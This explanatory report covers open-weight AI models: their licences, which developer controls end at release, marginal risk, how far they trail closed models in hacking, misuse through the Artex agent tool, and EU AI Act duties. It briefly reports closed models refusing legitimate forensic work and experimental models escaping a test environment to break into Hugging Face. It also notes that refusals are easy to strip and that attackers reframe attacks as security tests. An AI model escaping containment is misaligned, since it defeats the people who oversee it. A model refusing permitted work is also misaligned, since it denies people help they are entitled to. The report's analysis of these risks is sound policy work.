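# Regulating open-weight general-purpose AI models and assessing their risks

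## What is an open-weight model, and what can its developer no longer control?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and change. Weights are numbers that a training program adjusts repeatedly until the model produces useful output. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, distinguishes them from the model's architecture, which is the fixed plan of calculations to which training adds the weights.

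The weights are a set of very large files. Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to TrustList's *Ergo launch*. At two bytes per parameter, the weights fill 2.2 terabytes, and a compressed version takes up 626 gigabytes. Anyone with those files and enough hardware can run the model without anything more from Amazon.

Ergo is also a general-purpose AI model, the EU AI Act's term for a model that can do many distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many products. Amazon (2026) gives examples of Ergo using the same weights to write a chess program, sort a weekend's customer email and check documents against a policy. A regulator therefore can't judge such a model by one intended use, the way it might judge a medical device.

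Some rules instead sort these models by training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train them. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common estimate multiplies six operations by the number of active parameters (those the model uses on any one token) and by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Ergo has 55 billion active parameters. If Amazon had trained it on 20 trillion tokens (an invented figure), the total would be 6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion, or about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

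Three public bodies do much of the official work on general-purpose models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these models under the AI Act. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most advanced models, both open and closed. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST.

### The steps of release

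Models differ in how open they are. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, for example, is at the closed end. It had the highest score of any closed model on 3 December 2026 in the comparison in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Customers send requests to a service and receive answers without ever holding the weights, and the developer sets the terms of use.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service on 23 October and promised to publish the full weights by 4 November (*Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). It did so on time, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the files were on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models. From then on, anyone with the hardware could run the model privately and alter it.

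Weights alone don't show what data a model learned from. Some developers also publish part of the training data. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives Nvidia's Nemotron family (the largest recent member is Nemotron 3 Ultra) as the prime example, since Nvidia releases a good amount of the data but not all of it. Others publish the weights, all the data and the training code, which lets outsiders repeat the training or trace a behaviour back to its source. Lambert's most recent example is Olmo 3, which the research institute Ai2 released in November 2025. A public consortium in Switzerland has done the same with a national model that it trained on public supercomputers (Mozilla, *The State of Open Source AI*, 2026).

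Models released with more than their weights tend not to be the most capable. In Amazon's own runs of DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 77.9% of the tasks, while Nemotron 3 Ultra, a fuller release, solved 3.7%. Arguments about dangerous capabilities are therefore mostly about models whose developers publish the weights but not the other components.

### Why "open-weight" and "open-source" differ

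People often use "open-weight" and "open-source" interchangeably, and developers have a commercial reason to prefer "open-source". The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, version 1.0, requires much more than making a model's weights available to download. It starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes.

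A person can exercise those freedoms only with the right materials, so the definition has a second part that lists them. The developer must supply:

- the parameters, on terms that the Initiative approves;
- the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data;
- "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

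Under the third item, a developer who cannot lawfully share some of the training data may instead describe it, including its origin, its scope and how the developer selected it. The Initiative applies the same conditions to parts of a system, so even "open source weights" must come with the corresponding code and data information. Lambert uses "open source" more strictly, requiring the training data to be public too.

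Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none that supplied the data information. Several of the best-known models have ordinary open-source licences but still lack the required materials. DeepSeek's models and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 use the MIT licence, and Alibaba's Qwen models use Apache 2.0. Both licences let people use, change, sell and redistribute the files freely.

Others fail on the licence as well. By Lambert's account, a company that sells access to Meta's Muse Spark Open needs a separate agreement with Meta once it passes $20 million in revenue, and an acceptable-use policy limits what anyone may do with the model. Both terms conflict with the freedom to use a system for any purpose without asking permission. Licences can also tighten between versions. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence but GLM-5.3 under its own, which requires the largest companies,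 those above $10 billion, to go through a security review.

The licence matters much less for assessing misuse than for determining legal duties. An acceptable-use policy will not deter someone who plans to commit a crime with downloaded weights, and a weights-only release under strict terms gives that person the same files as a release under the MIT licence. But the EU AI Act grants some exemptions only if the licence meets conditions set out in the Act.

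### Which controls end at publication

Developers protect a model with two kinds of safeguards. Model-level safeguards are built into the weights, most commonly by training the model to refuse harmful requests. System-level safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and account bans, operate outside the model on the servers of whoever hosts it. The developer of a closed model has both kinds and can change the system-level safeguards at any time without retraining the model.

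The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows which controls a developer loses when it publishes a model's weights. The programmer Simon Willison tried the model on the day it was announced (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The weights were not yet public, so his request had to go through Moonshot's service. Any host in that position can log requests, look for patterns of misuse and close accounts. It can also use a classifier, a separate program that screens text, to block requests or answers. After 4 November, a user with enough hardware could run the same model on a private machine. Requests on that machine never reach Moonshot, so the company cannot log or screen them, and it has no account to close.

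Moonshot can still apply all of these controls on its own service, but anyone can now avoid them by running the model elsewhere. The people the controls were aimed at have the most reason to do so.

If someone finds a new way to get harmful answers from a closed model, its developer can change the one copy that everybody uses. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the flawed version remains usable as long as somebody keeps the files. The developer can't withdraw the model either. It can delete its page on Hugging Face, but the copies that others have made will still work. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) describes this as the absence of a "kill switch", though it argues for more American open-weight models.

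AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) lists much the same controls and concludes that a developer permanently loses them at release. For models with dangerous capabilities, it calls the result a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

The remaining safeguards are those built into the model, which are included in the released files. They are weak because people who hold the weights can often remove trained-in refusals with little effort. AISI's testers encountered few refusals even without removing them when they gave recent open-weight models hacking tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, mainly on reverse engineering, but this did not delay the testers for long.

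A developer can also try to leave the dangerous skill out of the model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot says it did this by cutting hacking data before it released the weights. This approach is more promising in principle than training a model to refuse, because a model that refuses still has the ability. But a developer's announcement can't settle whether the model will still lack the skill after other people train it further, which is a question of tamper resistance.

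The developer also keeps a legal claim under the licence after publication. Google's terms for the first three generations of its Gemma models even reserved a right to restrict use remotely, which would be hard to do with a copy on a disconnected machine. Google dropped this term and released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. Lambert notes that the courts have not tested many of these custom licence terms.

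Users value the same features that prevent developers from controlling open-weight models. AISI's list of the benefits of open weights includes that no data goes back to the provider and that no provider can change or retire a model people depend on. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff asked leading closed models to analyse the traces of the attack, but the models refused because their safeguards treated the forensic work as hacking, so the staff used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. The example is fair, though it comes from an advocate, since the report's writer works for Reflection, a company that develops open-weight models.

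How dangerous a given release is depends on its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of the tools people already have. A developer or regulator who misjudges this risk can correct the mistake after release if the model is closed, but only before release if it is open-weight.

### Who publishes, hosts and downloads the leading models

Chinese companies lead, though by less than they did in the summer. Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open models and found that downloads of Chinese models overtook those of American ones in the summer of 2025, after which the gap widened. Four large releases since September 2026 have changed which models are near the top. GLM-5.3 came out on 4 September according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, or in August according to Lambert's timeline. The French company Mistral published its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October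 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in November, and Ergo, Amazon's first open-weight language model, in December.

Amazon ran all four on DeepSWE and on its own private test, Ultra Long Horizon. The last row shows a closed model for comparison.

| Model | Developer | Weights public | DeepSWE | Ultra Long Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
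| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 4 November 2026 | 77.9 | 13.1 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 1 December 2026 | 74.2 | 20.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 4 September 2026 | 69.5 | 9.7 |
| Large 4 | Mistral (France) | late October 2026 | 59.1 | 7.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | closed | 75.2 | 72.6 |

In the table, the best open-weight model is level with or slightly ahead of the closed model Fable 5.2 on the public test, but none reaches a third of its score on the private one. Amazon chose the private tasks, and its own model ranks first among the open-weight models on them, so the order of the top four is somewhat suspect, but the gap to Fable 5.2 is too large for that to explain. Raschka uses an index of many tests and puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models and Ergo 177 days behind.

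Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models are among the most popular in the world, and in the United States, Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab all publish weights. Most US open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations or conversions of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's summer report.

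Nearly all of these files pass through Hugging Face, an American company. It holds more than three million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that Chinese models account for 41% of its downloads. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its models alone had passed three billion downloads in six months. These totals don't measure the number of users, because automated systems download the same files repeatedly. Counts of modified versions are also unreliable. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives of Qwen, while 凤凰网 cites a Hugging Face figure of just over 170,000. Neither count includes versions that people alter and keep on private servers.

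The most capable models make up a tiny part of this traffic. In the Hugging Face data that 华尔街见闻 summarises, models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads where the size is known, and models above 100 billion account for 1%. Few people own a machine that can hold 626 gigabytes of weights in memory, so most users of the largest open-weight models reach them through a company that runs them. Amazon, for instance, sells access to Ergo on its cloud service. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different hosts, eight of the ten busiest models in August 2026 were open-weight, and Mozilla counts seven of those eight as Chinese-built. Hosts can filter, monitor and ban just as a closed developer can. But each host decides whether to do so, and a customer it turns away can go to another host, or download the files and run them on rented hardware.

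## How much risk does releasing a model's weights add?

A developer that publishes weights can't take them back, but that doesn't show how much harm will follow. The marginal risk of a release excludes harm that people could have caused without it. For example, someone who uses an open-weight model to write scam emails could perhaps have written them with a closed model or by hand.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a six-step method for estimating marginal risk, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. Without such a method, researchers can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. One might warn that an open model gives accurate information about pandemic-causing pathogens, and another might reply that the internet already does. Both statements are true, but only the comparison with the internet concerns marginal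 risk.

### Six steps, worked through for one kind of hacking

Kapoor and colleagues apply the method to automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to search other software for security flaws.

1. Threat identification: the analyst names the misuse, the people likely to attempt it and their resources. Here, attackers ranging from lone hackers to state-sponsored groups use a model to find flaws they can exploit.
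2. Existing risk: the analyst establishes how much of this happens without open models. Attackers have long used fuzzers, programs that feed software malformed input until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for trying out break-ins. They also start with an advantage, since an attacker needs one flaw and a defender has to cover them all.
3. Existing defences: organisations arrange their defences in layers so that one flaw doesn't expose everything. They can run the same search tools on their own software, and some pay bounties to outsiders who report flaws.
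4. Evidence of marginal risk: the analyst looks for harm that exceeds the existing risk and gets past the existing defences. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with open models. Keeping a model closed would not obviously have helped, because security engineers search for flaws too, and a developer who monitors requests can't easily tell them from attackers.
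5. Ease of defending: the analyst considers how defences could adapt. Researchers had already used language models to extend a popular fuzzing tool, OSS-Fuzz, and Google had added them to its malware scanner, VirusTotal.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions: the analyst states what the conclusion depends on. This one depends on defenders having better tools than attackers and investing in them, and on more capable models not changing the balance dramatically.

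Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. Following the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images made of people without their consent. People had been able to make such images in Photoshop for years, but they can train an open image generator to depict a specific person, and non-experts can then use the trained version on a phone or laptop. There were already victims. Platforms can take down the images and the specially trained versions, but nobody can recall the original generators.

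Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. They add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show on its own that open models increase the risk.

### When small additions accumulate

A regulator that compares each release with the tools already available could approve every release in a series without noticing that together they add a lot of risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model raises the expected harm from some kind of attack by 5% over its predecessor. Each increase looks small, but after 15 releases the expected harm has doubled. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a developer can point to a rival's recent model and correctly say that its own adds little.

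The method can address this because Kapoor and colleagues allow baselines other than the present state of the world, including hypothetical ones. An analyst can compare today's models with the tools of early 2024, or with a world in which developers offered the same models only as a service. The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A developer that withholds one model leaves its rivals' weights available, so the right measure of its choice is the small risk that model would add. A legislature can write a rule for every developer, so it should consider the total risk that all their models add.

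A fixed baseline answers the objection in principle, but it gets harder to use every year. Defences have also changed since 2024, and nobody can observe how many attacks would have happened without open models.

Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since attackers sometimes get past their safeguards. The more easily attackers can do this, the less risk an open release adds compared with a closed one.

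Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge gaps in their method that choosing a different baseline wouldn't fix. The method doesn't cover risks nobody has thought of yet. It also provides no way to weigh the risk of a release against its benefits, or against the downsides of not releasing, so even a perfect estimate of marginal risk wouldn't be enough to decide whether to release the weights.

### What people gain from published weights

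Privacy is the most direct benefit. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines can use it with patient records, and train it further on them, without sending the records to anyone. Banks benefit similarly. An organization loses this benefit if it uses a hosting company, which receives its data much as the developer of a closed model would.

Open-weight models also tend to be cheaper, because the user pays only for computing and can choose among competing hosts. In AISI's July tests, they cost much less than the closed models they matched, and in one comparison cost about 1/45 as much per task.

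Open weights help competition by letting a small company build on a model it could never have afforded to train. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early-2024 prices. They don't expect open weights to reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply chips and computing power. They also say open developers are at a disadvantage because they generally lack the user feedback and conversation logs that closed developers use to improve their models.

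Variety among AI products is good for security. If thousands of products depend on one model, they share its flaws, much as computers everywhere shared the Meltdown and Spectre flaws because so many used Intel and ARM-based processors. When companies modify open models, their products behave less alike.

Open weights also let users decide which uses are acceptable without depending on the supplier, as Hugging Face staff did when they turned to GLM-5.2 during the July break-in. People disagree about how far this example generalises. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than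 a hospital can adapt.

Some research is impossible without weights. Scientists who study how a model works internally have to read its weights and the intermediate values it computes, and AISI says some of its own safety research needs this access. Other researchers need a model without filters. Kapoor and colleagues cite researchers who simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed. Scientists also need old models to stay available so they can repeat earlier experiments. But some research also needs the training data, for instance to check whether a model had already seen the test questions.

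Many of these benefits don't require the most capable models. A clinic that summarises notes may never need a model that can plan a network attack. Restricting only the most capable releases would therefore preserve more of these benefits than a general restriction. Security teams would lose the most, since they want the strongest model they can run privately.

### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

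In a July 2026 study, AISI measured the capability lag in hacking, which is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each a candidate for the most capable open-weight hacking model when it came out, and compared them with earlier closed models.

One set of tests consisted of narrow tasks, each covering a specific skill such as attacking a website, breaking cryptography or working out what a compiled program does. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks so it could compare the results with older ones. It rated 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with about one to three years in the field, 19 for someone with three to ten, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

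AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack without help on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 machines, and a complete attack requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag | Cost, open against closed |
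|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | $6.12 against $15.17 per task (Opus 4.6) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 against $12.50 per task |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months | $46 against $85 per run |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | below Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months | $1.19 per run |

The costs per task cover only tasks that both models solved every time. All the costs assume the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

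AISI estimates an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This estimate fits the best open-weight model better than open-weight models in general. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not the strongest of its time.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has only a few such networks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It's unclear from the results whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan. The network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a good score doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-defended company. But AISI did little elicitation (work to bring out the most a model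 can do), so it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly.

Other measurements are close to AISI's. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that lag for the newer GLM-5.3, using an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from hacking tests. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability in the first part of 2026. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but that it was significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

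### The lag as preparation time

AISI cares about the lag because defenders can use it to prepare. Defenders with access to a new closed model have some months to find and fix security flaws before the release of an open-weight model that has similar hacking ability but lacks the closed developer's controls.

Anthropic tried to use this time in April 2026, when it announced its closed model Claude Mythos Preview and launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, Epoch AI reports. By November, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month, according to Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). However, a patch protects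 only the organisations that install it, so a few months' warning helps the slowest organisations least.

In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported tests of two much stronger closed models on a simulated network with better security than The Last Ones and no deliberate way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

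AISI had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra initial access, so the results don't show what an ordinary OpenAI customer can do. But users of an equally capable open-weight model could remove or avoid its safeguards, so AISI's test conditions would be more realistic for that model.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, a comparable one would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. AISI had warned in July against relying on this kind of extrapolation. It had measured the lag only for closed models released up to February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps it had seen. A lag measured during steadier progress might not hold after such jumps.

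The Decoder gives one reason why the lag between open and closed models might lengthen. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, but closed services block the most advanced hacking requests, so answers to them are scarce. The results for Kimi K3 fit this explanation. It never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 attempts in NIST's assessment, while the best models averaged 20.

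Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has since caught up with part of the spring jump. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new and better-protected networks. Moonshot published the Kimi weights on 4 November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. Kimi achieved this result even though Moonshot had reportedly removed hacking data.

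AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held", which makes the 2027 dates more plausible. They are still only a rough guide, because neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network. Even if the lag stays constant, the abilities that become public after it keep growing.

### Attackers already use open-weight models

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues could find no successful use of open models for their hacking example. By late 2026, there was plenty of evidence of a closely related misuse, in which attackers use AI agents to look for known weaknesses in an organisation's systems and break in.

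Artex is a free tool that connects a language model to hacking software and lets the model run most of an attack. Its developer put it online in August 2026 and later removed it, but copies still circulate. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) describes an FBI warning of 13 November that some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Artex also works with closed models, but Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, were the most common on the installations that the FBI knew attackers controlled. According to the FBI, this was because these models are capable and fairly cheap, and show no visible guardrails when a user presents an attack as a security test.

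The security company CrowdStrike linked one campaign to a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda. The group used Artex with DeepSeek to target more than 200 organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work and reports extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries, though no government or victim has publicly confirmed this account. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that used Artex to speed up their existing methods.

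Artex was also reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission that disrupted its personnel systems for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The Commission has not confirmed that the tool was Artex, and no public account identifies the model, so the case can't count as evidence about open weights.

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that attackers combine widely available hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (people who sell unauthorised access to AI services). The NCSC found that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness but had become faster, cheaper and more thorough. It also found that they are noisy and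 so, for now, easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

The resellers affect the estimate because they also give attackers access to closed models. Greig reports that Amazon found groups that stole credentials for AI services and used them to pay for the search for more credentials. If open-weight models were unavailable, some of these attackers would use closed models instead.

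It is also unclear how much the published weights contributed to the DeepSeek cases. The FBI's alert, as Greig describes it, doesn't establish whether attackers ran the model themselves or sent requests to a hosted service. If they used DeepSeek's own service, the fault was in how the company ran that service, not in the release of the weights. Investigators who obtain an Artex installation could check where it sent its requests, and publishing the findings would do a lot to settle the question.

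The 2024 conclusion that marginal risk is low still looks out of date for hacking. It rested on the assumption that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and that the balance would not shift much. David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, now expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Open-weight models have probably added some risk, mostly for organisations with poor basic security, but nobody has measured how much.

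### The evidence on biology is thinner

There is much less evidence on biological weapons. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Mouton and colleagues and by Patwardhan and colleagues, which found that language models did not give people significantly better access to the information needed for an attack than the internet alone. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, and that later stages might have stronger safeguards.

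These results are weak evidence about the models of December 2026. The studies used much less capable systems, and they measured access to information rather than whether a person could do the laboratory work. AISI's estimate of the lag doesn't help here, because AISI says its hacking results don't support conclusions about other abilities. A more direct test is to deliberately train an open-weight model for dangerous biology and measure how capable it becomes, as OpenAI did with its own models in 2025.

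The evidence doesn't support claiming either that open-weight models add serious biological risk or that they add none. The evidence on hacking accumulated through cases of real misuse, but waiting for such cases would be a poor way to assess biological risk, because a new pathogen could spread for months before a vaccine was ready. Software companies can often patch a flaw within days.

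## What does the EU AI Act require of developers who release open models?

The EU AI Act imposes a short list of duties on every developer of a general-purpose model and removes some of them if the release counts as open source. It adds stricter duties if the model carries systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Such a model also loses the open-source exemption, so on paper developers of the most capable open-weight models have the same duties as developers of closed ones. The Act does not base these duties on how much risk a release adds beyond what people can already do.

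The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the rules authoritatively.

### A free download counts as placing a model on the market

The Act's duties fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A free release counts as placing a model on the market if it is part of a commercial activity, and a provider can be based outside the EU. When a developer uploads a model to a repository such as Hugging Face, the developer, not the repository, is the provider.

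The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The compute threshold is low enough that Ergo would exceed it after training on about 300 billion tokens of text.

A developer can avoid the duties by clearly excluding the EU market. Meta did something close to this in 2025, when its terms for Llama 4 withheld the licence from people and companies based in the EU. If a developer has excluded the EU but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company becomes the provider.

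### Which duties an open-source release escapes

The table applies the duties in Articles 53 to 55 to a release that meets all the conditions for the exemption.

| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office | Exempt | Applies |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Applies |
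| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |
| Cooperate with the Commission and national authorities | Applies | Applies |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | Does not apply | Applies |

The technical documentation covers the model's design, its training data, how the developer trained and tested it, and how much computing power and energy this took. The developer must give this documentation to the AI Office on request. The documentation for companies that build the model into their products explains what the model can and can't do and how to integrate it. Those companies need this information partly to meet their own duties under the Act.

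The European Commission's reasoning for the exemption is that the weights, architecture and instructions for use already provide enough transparency to replace the paperwork, and that open models help research and economic growth. But a release doesn't necessarily reveal what was in the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so developers must still have a copyright policy and summarize their training data. The policy must include a way to find and respect the notices that rightsholders use to keep their works out of data mining. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office.

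By the same reasoning, the exemption should not have covered the duty to document evaluation results, because published weights don't show how the developer tested the model or what the tests found. Many developers publish some results anyway, but they choose which ones. The AI Office can test the published model, but it can't recover results that the developer never wrote down.

Dropping the requirement for a representative also matters because Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models, and a representative would give the AI Office someone inside the EU to contact.

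### What qualifies as open source

A release must meet conditions on its licence, on the information published with it and on payment. Article 53, in the consolidated text that the Commission publishes (the European Commission's *Article 53*), requires a free and open-source licence that allows four things. The guidelines define them as follows:

- Access: anyone can obtain the model without paying. The developer may verify users for safety reasons, but may not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.
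- Use: the developer will not charge for use or restrict it through intellectual property rights, apart from terms on attribution and on sharing under comparable terms.
- Modification: anyone can change the model without payment or other restrictions.
- Distribution: anyone can pass on the original or a changed version, subject to limited conditions such as crediting the developer.

If one of these is missing, the exemption doesn't apply. But the licence may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. The Open Source Initiative's definition has no such exception.

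The developer must also publish the model's parameters, including the weights, and information on its architecture and how to use it. The usage information must cover at least the kinds of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means for building it into other systems. The developer does not have to publish the training code or detailed information about the training data, both of which the Open Source Initiative requires.

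The Commission treats more than a download fee as monetisation. A developer monetises a model by charging businesses for it, even if academics can use it free, or by making users buy support before they can get access. Offering the model only on the developer's own website also counts if users have to pay or see paid advertisements. So does collecting personal data in return for access, unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security and makes no commercial gain. A developer whose sign-up form feeds a marketing list could therefore lose the exemption.

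A model can still qualify for the open-source exemption if its developer sells optional services, such as access to a hosted copy, as Amazon does with Ergo, provided people can also download and use the model free. But Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only as a service for 12 days before it published the weights, so the model could not have qualified during those days, whatever its eventual licence.

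Three real licences show where the line falls.

The MIT licence, used for DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2, meets the AI Act's licence condition for open-source models because it requires users only to keep the copyright and licence notice. A model released under it counts as open source in EU law if the developer also publishes the required information on architecture and use, but it may still not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition.

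Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open almost certainly disqualifies the model from the Act's open-source exemption. The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms include extra licensing above a certain number of users and separate commercial licences for specific uses. Meta's requirement that sellers with more than $20 million in revenue sign a separate agreement works the same way. Meta's acceptable-use policy alone might not disqualify the model, if the policy's bans are proportionate to serious risks.

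Mistral released Large 2 in 2024 under its research licence, which allows research and non-commercial use but requires companies to buy a commercial licence for any other use. The model fails the licence test because the Commission names research-only terms as disqualifying, and it fails the payment test because commercial users have to pay.

GLM-5.3 is harder to judge because the security review that Z.ai requires of the largest companies might count as a proportionate safety term. It probably doesn't, because it looks more like a commercial threshold than a safety measure. A company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its use of a model will be, and a criminal working alone would face no review.

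A developer whose release fails the test may still legally publish the weights, but it must write the documentation and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative.

### How a model comes to have systemic risk

Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the text of Article 51 in force since July 2026, which classifies a model as having systemic risk in either of two cases. The first is when the model has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them when its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The second is when the Commission designates the model because its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

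For designation, the Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output;
- the model's capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end-users.

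The European Commission says autonomy and tool use can be decisive, which matters for models that can carry out a long hacking task. The two criteria about users are poorly suited to open-weight models, because people who download a model don't register as users with its developer, and download counts are a poor substitute. A popular open model could be very widely used in Europe with hardly any registered users there.

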